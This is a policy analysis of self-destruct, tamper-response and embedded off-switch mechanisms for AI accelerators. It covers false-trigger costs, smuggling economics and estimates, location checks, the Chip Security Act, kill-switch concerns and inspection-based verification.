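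| Situation | Tolerable added cost | Yearly false-trigger rate | Accelerators lost per year, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 1–2% | 0.25–0.5% | 250–500 |
| Required by regulation | 5% | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| High-level political support | 20% | 5% | 5,000 |

The price of an accelerator doesn't affect these rates, because a higher price raises the loss and the cost of the fleet in the same proportion. The real limits would be lower, since the same budget also has to cover the enclosure, spare GPUs, inspections and interrupted work.

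At 0.1% a year, false triggers would use up between a fifth and two-fifths of the tolerance for ordinary use. If any one of three such sensors could trigger destruction, the four-year loss would rise to 1.2%, above the lower limit. If a sealed rack's false-trigger rate grew with the number of GPUs inside, about a quarter of the racks would destroy themselves within four years, exceeding even the 20% tolerance.

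The designer has to limit how many accelerators one fault can destroy, as well as the average loss rate. A cooling failure that destroyed 5,000 accelerators once every 50 years would average 100 a year, or 0.1% of the fleet. But it would cost $150 million at once, and the operator might wait months for replacements.

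## Deterring theft, diversion and seizure in the supply chain

An attacker who expects to lose money by opening an accelerator will probably leave it closed. A self-destruct mechanism makes failure worse, because the attacker loses the accelerator as well as the work put into opening it. How much this deters attackers depends on how often attempts succeed, what a working accelerator is worth, and whether the attacker needs to open it at all.

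### The price of a failed attempt

Suppose a smuggler pays $30,000 for an accelerator with a built-in lock that stops it from running in the smuggler's country. Each attempt to remove the lock costs $5,000 in labour and equipment, and an unlocked accelerator sells for $50,000. These numbers are illustrative.

If a failed attempt to remove the lock does no damage, the smuggler can keep trying. With a success rate *p*, removal takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so each unlocked accelerator costs an average of 30,000 + 5,000/*p* dollars. The smuggler makes a profit when *p* is above 25%.

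If each failure destroys the accelerator, every attempt requires a new one and costs $35,000. The smuggler then profits only if 50,000*p* is more than 35,000, meaning the success rate *p* must be above 70%. At a success rate of 50%, self-destruct would turn a $10,000 profit per unlocked accelerator into a $20,000 loss.

These thresholds depend on the resale price. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling to China, suggests that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. For a $30,000 accelerator, that would be $45,000 to $60,000.

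| Value of an unlocked accelerator | Success rate needed if the attacker can retry | Success rate needed if failure destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | 33% | 78% |
| $50,000 | 25% | 70% |
| $60,000 | 17% | 58% |
| $100,000 | 7% | 35% |

The last row represents a severe shortage. Export controls that make accelerators scarce in a country also raise their price there, which weakens the deterrent.

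Self-destruct also makes an attack more expensive to develop. If a team failed 200 times before its method worked, those failures would cost about $1 million if a single accelerator survived them all, but $7 million if each failure destroyed one. The extra cost might stop a small gang but would not stop a state.

A state that already owns its accelerators has paid for the hardware, so a failed attack can lose it only the permitted use that the locked accelerator still offered. If that use is worth $30,000, the success rate above which an attack is worthwhile stays at 25% without self-destruct and 70% with it. But if other countries punish the state by withdrawing permission for every use, a locked accelerator becomes worthless, and an attack is worthwhile at any success rate above 10%, with or without self-destruct.

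Self-destruct still limits how many accelerators such a state can unlock. At a success rate of 20%, a state with 100,000 accelerators would end up with 20,000 working ones. Without self-destruct, it could retry after each failure and would eventually unlock nearly all of them.

### When one success is enough

The resale value of the hardware hardly matters to a thief who wants model weights. At a success rate of 1% per device, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the thief had to buy every device at $35,000 each, those attempts would cost $10.5 million. If the weights were worth $100 million to a competitor, an attempt would be profitable on average at any success rate above 0.035%.

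The calculation assumes that the thief can obtain 300 devices that contain the weights. Such devices are not for sale and normally sit in a data centre, where the owner can respond to the first alarm by moving the model or calling the police. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success, so a thief who gets ten attempts has a chance of about 10%. A prompt response to the first alarm therefore protects the weights much better than the threat of losing a $30,000 chip.

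A developer that installs its model on sealed accelerators in customers' buildings gives up some of this protection. An attacker could pose as several customers, collect many devices and open them all on the same day.

### From the fab to the second-hand market

An accelerator changes hands several times before anyone uses it. The table assumes that the manufacturer arms the mechanism at packaging or later.

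| Stage | What self-destruct can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fab, where the dies are made | Nothing | Stolen dies, unrecorded production, hidden changes to the design |
| Packaging | Tampering after arming | Packages that someone diverts before arming |
| Server assembly | Removal of a lock or key from an armed accelerator | Unarmed accelerators, and complete servers sold to a front company |
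| Reseller and transport | Tampering on the way | Sealed servers sent on to another country |
| Data centre | Theft of weights, removal of usage limits | Remote use by a forbidden customer |
| Resale | Unlocking | Accelerators that already work |

Arming chips early shortens the time they are unprotected at the start of the supply chain. The BSides Las Vegas talk on detonators suggests that manufacturers should package valuable chips with a tamper sensor and a destructive device during manufacture. Dies at the fab would still have no protection, and every later handler would have to move an armed device safely.

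Records have to cover the period before the self-destruct mechanism is armed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that an international body oversee production and keep a registry of fabs, AI chips and data centres. A registry could reveal that a fab made more dies than it declared, which no sensor in a finished accelerator can detect.

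One recent smuggling method involves taking hardware apart. According to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*, smugglers attach high-bandwidth memory to worthless processors so that the package passes export rules as a low-end chip. Workshops in Shenzhen then heat the package and pry off the memory. A self-destruct mechanism wouldn't stop this, because smugglers who commission the packages themselves would leave it out.

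Most known diversion happens later and involves complete servers. On 3 December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing NVIDIA chips. In his view, the diversion happens after NVIDIA sells the chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for data centres and cloud providers (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

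The largest criminal case fits that account. US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. According to Epoch AI, the indictment says that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 and suggests that at least half of the total did.

The greatest weakness of self-destruct as a defence against smuggling is that the recipient of a smuggled server can use it without opening the accelerators inside. The accelerators could be armed and sealed for the whole journey, and the mechanism would still never fire, because the recipient only needs to plug the server in.

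Simple checks on the buyer can detect some of these cases. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) points out that the servers one Bangkok company reportedly received in the Supermicro case would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

At the data-centre stage, even finding the hardware can be difficult. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips between 2023 and November 2025. When NVIDIA audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000. NVIDIA said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. NVIDIA later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

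Megaspeed also rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald describes such remote access as generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. The accelerators stay closed and in their declared location, so neither a tamper sensor nor a location check would detect it.

Self-destruct could have more effect on the second-hand market. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent repair shops in China that salvage components from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand. These shops have some of the skills needed to remove a lock. An armed enclosure would make their mistakes expensive, but it would also prevent honest repairs.

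Salvage slightly weakens the deterrent. If the parts of a destroyed accelerator sold for $5,000, the success rate needed for a profit would fall from 70% to 67%. A mechanism that destroyed the compute dies but not the memory stacks might leave considerably more to sell.

### How much smuggling there is

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

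Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. One adds up known diversion cases and allows for undetected ones, which gives a median of 530,000. The other estimates how many vendors operate in China and how much each sells, which gives 700,000. The biggest unknown is how much diversion goes unnoticed. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all diversion.

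The public allegations behind the estimate total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, including 111,000 for Megaspeed's missing chips. If NVIDIA has since found those chips, as it says, the total falls to about 171,000.

In November 2026, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) gave a higher figure in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*. They write that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to as many as 1.5 million GPUs, or 1,000 watts each. But a B200 uses up to 1,200 watts, not counting its share of the power for CPUs and cooling. At 2,000 watts per GPU, the same power would supply 750,000 GPUs.

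Trade statistics offer a partial check for diversion. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found a much larger gap for Taiwan, with China reporting server imports worth 75 times the exports Taiwan reports. Such gaps arise because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's as an export to China.

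Some of those servers are ordinary ones that anyone may export to China. But servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which Nanos and colleagues think is possible only for AI hardware. They put the value visible in public trade data at no less than about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight GPUs, that would be about 220,000 GPUs. Adding Epoch AI's median of 466,000 individual chips through 2025 gives roughly 690,000 chips. At 2,000 watts each, they would need about 1.4 gigawatts, which is fairly close to 1.5 gigawatts. The agreement is encouraging but loose, since every step involves an assumption.

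NVIDIA's public position changed as this evidence accumulated. The company had called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. In his written testimony of 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for cooperation between industry and government.

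Tighter rules have already begun to shift smuggling to new routes. On 19 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to AI computing power, with new licence requirements for shipments to several Southeast Asian countries. By early December, smugglers were turning to Europe, according to *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026).

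### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check could give smugglers a reason to open accelerators and extract their secret keys. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the accelerator a random number. The accelerator signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the accelerator must be within about 1,000 km of the server. A slow network can make an accelerator seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

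The result can be trusted only if the key stays secret. Someone who extracted it could put it in a cheap computer in Malaysia, which would answer every ping while the accelerator worked in China. The attacks on server processors in 2025 showed that people can extract such keys with inexpensive equipment. Zeroization is enough here, because an accelerator that loses its key can no longer answer and will appear missing.

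An accelerator that a location check shows as missing still works. To make a smuggled accelerator useless, the check has to control whether it runs, for example through firmware that needs regular approval from the manufacturer or a regulator. The buyer then has to remove that control, and self-destruct makes the attempt risky. The smuggler is then in the same position as in the earlier example, but with a 70% threshold instead of 25%. Tamper response therefore helps against smuggling mainly by protecting a location check.

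NVIDIA's existing tool does much less than this. Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, is software that lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use it. The company also announced a chief compliance officer and a national security team, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Nvidia Tries to Get Ahead of Jensen Huang’s Week From Hell*.

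A smuggler can leave the software off. The requirement still helps, because a customer whose GPUs stop reporting has to explain why, and a front company would have to produce plausible reports for hardware it had already shipped elsewhere. Huang told the senators that not all customers or countries would necessarily accept the technology. Some of that reluctance comes from fear of a hidden switch.

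The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require some form of check on exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether a product has gone to a forbidden destination, as far as practicable.

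That definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and periodic inspections of the buyer's site qualify. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because predictable visits give the owner time to arrange what the inspector will see. If the Commerce Department accepted inspections alone, manufacturers could comply without adding any hardware, let alone a tamper response.

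The industry disputes whether the stronger options are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says NVIDIA representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

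As of 9 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to passing but was not yet law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the bill includes the act and that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that the bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow.

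A chipmaker needs much longer than the one-year deadline to redesign an accelerator, so the first checks would have to rely on firmware, software or inspections. Any enclosure to protect them would have to be retrofitted.

### Seizure in a conflict

An army that captures a data centre has no reason to hide and can take its time. If the accelerators need no permission to run, the army can use them in their racks without triggering a tamper response, just as someone could use smuggled ones.

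If each accelerator needed a fresh authorisation every 30 days, a captor would have at most a month of use before having to break the control. The captor paid nothing for the hardware, and locked accelerators would be worthless to it. At $5,000 per attempt and $50,000 per working accelerator, attacks would therefore be profitable above a 10% success rate, whether or not failures destroyed anything. Self-destruct would still reduce the captor's gain. With 100,000 captured accelerators and a 20% success rate, the captor would spend $500 million on attempts and get 20,000 working accelerators, worth $1 billion. If failures did no damage, it could keep trying until it had unlocked the whole fleet, spending $2.5 billion for accelerators worth $5 billion.

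In a war, a blackout or a cut cable could also trigger the mechanism in accelerators that nobody has captured, by stopping authorisations from reaching them. The period would therefore have to be long enough to outlast such failures. A mechanism that fires when its battery runs low is riskier still, because a power cut that outlasted the batteries could destroy an entire fleet. The battery lasted only about four months in the earlier example of a mechanism with a charged capacitor.

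The best-known comparison is with chip factories. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, and the chipmaker TSMC could remotely disable those machines if China invaded Taiwan. Each machine is about the size of a bus and needs regular servicing by ASML. A captor who reversed the shutdown would still have trouble keeping the machine running without ASML's parts and engineers.

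Accelerators lack most of these advantages. A captor can load thousands of them onto lorries, connect them elsewhere and run them for years without the manufacturer's help. A mechanism that disables an accelerator therefore has to work without outside support, whereas a temporary shutdown that the captor can't repair may be enough for a lithography machine. Remote shutdown also depends on someone sending the command in time, but a tamper response still works after communications fail.

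Disabling the machines wouldn't protect the chips already in the building. If a fab produced 4 million dies a year and each spent three months in production, about a million would be on the line at any time. None would have a working tamper response, so staff who wanted to keep them from the captor would have to destroy them by hand. The captor would still need to package any surviving dies with memory, which may be difficult in a war.

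Patel and colleagues argue that the United States could almost instantly cut off Chinese companies' access to computing power they rent abroad, by political pressure or by force. This is simpler than a self-destruct mechanism and leaves the hardware undamaged, but it works only while the United States or a cooperative government has influence over the data centre.

### Public tests and secret designs

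Deterrence depends on how likely attackers think they are to succeed. Suppose the true success rate is 20%, but a smuggler thinks it is 80%. The smuggler goes ahead, expecting to earn $5,000 per attempt, but loses $25,000 on average. The mechanism works, but it doesn't deter the smuggler until the losses mount. If the accelerators were stolen or captured, their former owner loses them too.

Public tests could correct such beliefs. A manufacturer could invite skilled teams to attack armed accelerators and publish the results. If every attempt fails, a simple calculation shows how many attempts support a given claim with 95% confidence, at $35,000 each:

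| Purpose | Success rate to rule out | Failed attacks needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making smuggled accelerators unprofitable to unlock | 70% or more | 3 | $105,000 |
| Making captured accelerators unprofitable to unlock | 10% or more | 29 | About $1 million |
| Protecting weights from repeated theft | 1% or more | 299 | About $10.5 million |

It takes little evidence to show that a self-destruct mechanism would deter smugglers, because it needs to defeat only about a third of their attempts. Showing that it would protect model weights takes so many tests that a manufacturer could hardly repeat them for every new accelerator.

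The results of a public test apply only to the teams and methods involved. A state laboratory with better equipment might defeat the mechanism far more often, and an attacker who found one reliable method could reuse it. A public test is therefore stronger evidence that the mechanism would stop smugglers than that it would stop states, and manufacturers would have to repeat the test as attack techniques improved.

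Publicity can also undermine deterrence. Three of the six detonator tests in the BSides Las Vegas talk had little, no or unclear effect, and anyone planning an attack can read about them. A manufacturer that kept such results secret might deter some attackers for a while, but only by letting them think the mechanism was more reliable than it was.

If the design is secret, attackers have to open accelerators to find out where the sensors and capacitors are, and each mistake can trigger self-destruct and ruin an accelerator. That is an obstacle for a repair shop, but for a state, 200 destroyed accelerators would be a modest research expense, and it might get the drawings from a supplier or an employee instead. Once the design leaks, secrecy no longer protects any of the devices that share it, which could number in the millions.

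A more serious drawback of secrecy is that fewer people look for flaws. Aarne and Petrie argue that chipmakers often compromise on security testing in the rush to stay ahead of competitors, and that buyers are poorly equipped to judge how secure the chips are. They expect a patient, open process with expert review to produce significantly more secure chips, and cite OpenTitan as a promising example. The finding that extreme cold can disable OpenTitan's alarm is embarrassing, but designers can now fix the flaw.

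Countries may not accept a secret design under a treaty, because they have to trust that nobody built in a weakness. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency built weaknesses into two encryption standards. A hidden flaw could be even harder to find in an enclosure, because the design of physical defences is a less established science than cryptography and less suited to mathematical proof.

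Their remedy is a joint design in which participants justify every choice to one another. Countries that can't cooperate that closely could each build an enclosure and place one inside the other, so that an attacker would need to defeat both. This would cost more and trap more heat, which is already the hardest constraint for an accelerator.

A manufacturer could publish the design and test results but keep secret whatever differs between devices, such as their keys, the random variations in a PUF cover or the settings of a radio sensor's reflectors. An attacker who learned one device's secrets would then gain little help in attacking another. The layout of the mesh and capacitors is harder to vary in mass production, so the mechanism has to remain strong even when attackers know the exact layout.

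## Control of the trigger and alternatives that spare the chip

A chip's manufacturer, a government or a hacker might find a way to trigger its self-destruct mechanism. Buyers who believe this may refuse the chip even if nobody ever tries.

### The fear of an outside trigger

Chinese regulators raised a similar fear in 2025 about an ordinary accelerator, the H20, which NVIDIA sold to Chinese customers. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over concerns that someone could track the chip and turn it off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that Chinese law doesn't usually treat a summons as a penalty. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a means of remote access or control.

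On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20 despite the denial. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, where a remote shutdown would do the most harm.

NVIDIA set out its own objection that month. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. It compares building one in to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read encrypted messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip.

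Most of this argument concerns switches that someone can operate remotely without the user's knowledge. A self-destruct mechanism that the manufacturer disclosed and that responded only to its own sensors would be neither remote nor secret. But NVIDIA also objects to any hardware control that the user can't turn off. A mechanism that enforces a treaty has to be beyond the owner's control, so disclosure alone wouldn't satisfy that objection.

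The US government wants protection from outside shutdown too. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system their personnel depend on. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time.

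The rule refers to AI systems rather than chips, although the memorandum elsewhere counts chips and accelerators as part of the AI technology stack. An accelerator that needed its manufacturer's permission to run would probably break the rule, because the manufacturer could stop the system by withholding permission. A self-destruct mechanism with no outside trigger might comply, but an agency could still reject it because an adversary who got close enough to set off the sensors could disable the system.

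Congress has also tried to keep kill switches out of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require checks on where exported AI chips go. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes a version that would have had the Commerce Department assess mechanisms that could slow a chip down or switch it off. Huizenga (2026) offered different wording for the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Under that wording, nothing in the section directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

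The clause on kill switches states only that the section doesn't tell the department to require them, so a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, overstates the clause by saying that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The amendment also calls for yearly studies of ways to prevent tampering, including whether each method would introduce new vulnerabilities, so a later rule could require tamper response.

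### What the safeguards leave unproved

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a design, flexHEG, that has no remote trigger. The tamper sensors and the response are self-contained and separate from the rule-checking processor, so a hacker who took over that processor would have no connection through which to trigger the response.

Even if the self-destruct mechanism were completely isolated, a hacker who controlled the cooling system could set off a heat sensor. Isolation would also prevent the mechanism from accepting a signed order to disarm for repairs. If the designer adds a connection for that order, an attacker can try to exploit it.

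The proposal also gives outsiders a way to stop the accelerator without destroying it. The rule-checking processor could require a firmware update every three months, for example, and block the accelerator if none arrived. Whoever signs the updates could then shut down every accelerator by refusing to sign.

Requiring several governments to sign makes it harder for one of them to impose a rule, but it can make a shutdown easier. With five signers, the numbers are:

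| Signatures required | Signers needed to impose a rule | Signers needed to stop the accelerators by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If all five must sign, any one government can stop everyone's accelerators by refusing to sign. Accelerators could instead keep running under the old rules when an update is late, but known security flaws would then remain unpatched. The overview also lists "irrevocably allowed workloads" among possible basic rules, which would guarantee some uses whatever the signers decided. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. A group that gathered enough signatures once could therefore give itself lasting control.

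All these protections depend on the hardware matching its published design. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the rule-checking processor's design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. The processor could also be a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Its regular structure might make unauthorised changes easier to see. Users could arrange the same logic in different ways, so a saboteur at the factory couldn't predict where to attack it.

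Sampling works best against a flaw that would let someone disable a whole fleet, because most of the chips would need to have it. A single scan might find the flaw if it is visible. A saboteur who wanted to disable only a few important accelerators could alter one chip in a thousand. Inspectors who scanned 300 random chips would then have a 74% chance of missing every altered one (0.999³⁰⁰). They would need to scan about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5%, and a thorough scan destroys the chip.

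A small, simple processor is also much easier to scan than an accelerator with billions of transistors and a secret design. Antifuses spread throughout the compute circuits would be hard for an attacker to repair, but Petrie and Aarne warn that spreading flexHEG hardware throughout an accelerator would make outside audits difficult. A factory could add a hidden circuit that fires the antifuses when a particular pattern of data arrives, which would give the accelerator a remote trigger even if the sensors were perfectly isolated.

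A two-of-three vote among rule-checking processors from different manufacturers guards against a single dishonest supplier, but only if the processors come from different factories. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes TSMC as the dominant manufacturer of AI chips. Simple processors could come from older factories in different countries, but the accelerator they control would probably still come from TSMC. The processors' vote can't prevent a circuit hidden in the accelerator from firing the antifuses.

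The overview acknowledges that an early international system wouldn't be entirely trustworthy, because no international body would have watched the chips being made. It proposes moving production of the key components to separate, closely supervised facilities. That would make it harder to plant flaws in new chips, but it couldn't prove that existing chips had none.

### How an embedded off-switch works

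An off-switch can enforce a limit without destroying anything. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, published in September 2025, James Petrie proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing, and stops that operation unless the block has recently received permission.

The process has six steps:

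1. When the chip powers on, each block sets its usage allowance to zero.
2. Each block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The chip collects the nonces and sends them, usually through its owner, to whoever authorises its use.
4. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce with a private key and sends the licences back.
5. Each block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the licence is valid, the block increases its allowance.
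6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working until it receives another licence.

The chip stops when its permission runs out, so nobody has to send it an "off" command. Petrie chose this approach because a command might never reach a stolen chip that is shielded or disconnected from the internet.

The nonce prevents an owner from using a licence twice. It is 128 bits long, so it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, licensed twice a day for five years, would use about 3.65 trillion licences. The chance of a new nonce matching any earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁶.

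A licence might last for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection. If the connection stayed down longer, staff could carry the nonces and licences on a storage device. But every restart resets the allowance to zero, so after a power cut a data centre would need new licences for all its chips before it could resume work.

Petrie estimates how much chip area the blocks would use, rather than how much they would cost. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, which brings a block to just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Engineering time may be the larger burden, because placing thousands of blocks complicates the chip's layout and a faulty block could stop legitimate work. The chip also has to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which could worry operators of data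 centres deliberately cut off from outside networks.

### Whether the off-switch needs an enclosure

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once. Petrie argues that the embedded off-switch reverses this, because an attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits those blocks control. In the main design, the blocks also store no secret key, so reading the chip's contents wouldn't help anyone forge a licence. For these reasons the off-switch could work without a destructive enclosure, though Petrie doesn't say that an enclosure is unnecessary and lists one among several extra defences against physical tampering.

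The main goal is to resist a secret, non-government project with a budget of about $1 billion, aimed at unlocking at least 10,000 chips. A more ambitious goal is to resist a state that openly attacks its own chips.

One such attack would use a focused ion beam to cut or rewire the blocks. At the rates assumed earlier for repairing antifuses, disabling 5,000 blocks would cost about $17,000 per chip, which a state short of accelerators might pay. The number of blocks alone is therefore not enough protection, and raising it to 100,000 would take up about 5% of an H100.

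The defence depends more on how difficult each edit is. Petrie notes that the features on leading chips are smaller than most common ion beam tools can resolve. Designers could place the security transistors right next to the circuits they control, so that a slip would damage both. Even a small risk of damage per edit would ruin most chips over thousands of edits, as with repairing antifuses. The attacker would risk losing the accelerator, as with self-destruct, but the chip would need no sensor, battery or stored energy.

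Voltage and laser glitches may be a greater threat. Petrie argues that an attacker would have to glitch thousands of separate circuits, and suggests randomising when each one performs its checks. However, the circuits share a power supply, so one disturbance could affect many at once. A test on a chip would show whether they fail independently, but the paper reports none.

If some circuits could run calculations without passing through any block, an attacker could rewrite software to use only those circuits, so auditors would have to check the layout for them. A future quantum computer might also forge signatures, so Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip. One kind needs no cryptography and relies on 10,000 secret bits shared with the authoriser. After five years, an attacker who had recorded every licence would still have to guess about 25 bits, which would take roughly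 a year at one guess per second.

The authoriser's private keys are the most dangerous weak point. A thief who copied them could issue unlimited licences. Someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips, so the switch is reversible only while a copy of the keys exists. Petrie recommends storing backups in several places, requiring several parties to cooperate to use the keys, and giving different batches of chips different keys.

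The objection about outside control is also stronger for an off-switch, because it gives the authoriser a say in the accelerator's daily use. That makes it much closer to the parking brake in NVIDIA's analogy than a self-destruct mechanism with a purely local trigger, which gives nobody such a say. The advantage of an off-switch is that a wrong decision wastes time instead of ruining the accelerator.

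### Seals, cameras and inspectors

Tamper-evident seals let inspectors check whether a promise has been kept without giving them the power to stop an accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining seals with round-the-clock cameras, which data centres typically already have.

Checking a small sample is enough to catch large-scale cheating. Suppose a state has secretly opened 10,000 of its 100,000 accelerators. Inspectors who choose 29 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only half of the broken seals they examine, they need to check 59 for the same chance. Attackers could reportedly defeat Cold War seals, but this is therefore less worrying for a large stock of accelerators than for a single valuable device.

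The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms and inspectors. If these can't provide enough assurance, owners must switch the hardware off, and inspectors or another approved method must continually confirm that it stays off. This spares the chips, but a government could expel the inspectors and switch the hardware back on the same day.

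Fast detection might be enough to keep a state from leaving. In a simple model reported in the flexHEG overview, a state values the current balance of power at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe at 0. If the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the state would otherwise have a 75% chance of winning, leaving is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as staying. Faster detection would give rivals more time to respond and make leaving less attractive. But a government that thought the risk was small, or valued victory much more highly, would still leave.

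Seals also look easier to develop than self-destruct. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated how feasible each approach was and how long it would take to design and introduce:

| Approach | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring everything that enters or leaves a data centre | High | Under 2 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | High | 1–5 years |
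| Firmware licences on existing chips | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Tamper-proof chips that destroy their own capabilities | Medium | 1–5 years |
| The main flexHEG design | Medium | 2–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart use "High" to mean that they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that some invention is still necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. They assume political will comparable to that behind the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, call their assumptions very optimistic, and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

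No government has made an effort on that scale, so the lack of a self-destructing accelerator two years later doesn't disprove the estimate. The estimate's lower end looks too short for anything built into a new chip, since Petrie and Aarne later estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years. One to five years is more plausible for an enclosure retrofitted to existing hardware.

### Matching the method to the purpose

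A tamper-responsive enclosure that erases keys and data is the best way to protect model weights, and also destroying the chip would add little. An off-switch can stop a stolen accelerator from computing, but it doesn't hide the data inside.

Seals, cameras and random inspections are the best starting point for verifying a promise. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Where inspectors also rely on reports signed by the accelerators, opening the enclosure should erase the signing key. None of these measures requires a way to disable the hardware.

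If a state no longer cares about being discovered breaking a promise, enforcing that promise requires an off-switch or a self-destruct mechanism. For new accelerators, an embedded off-switch looks better if the countries involved can agree on who issues the licences, because mistakes are reversible and there is no enclosure to cool. Existing accelerators can't have an embedded off-switch, and firmware licences are weaker. Scher and Thiergart consider them very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state. A retrofitted rule-checking processor would therefore need an enclosure and a self-destruct mechanism to stop the owner from removing it.

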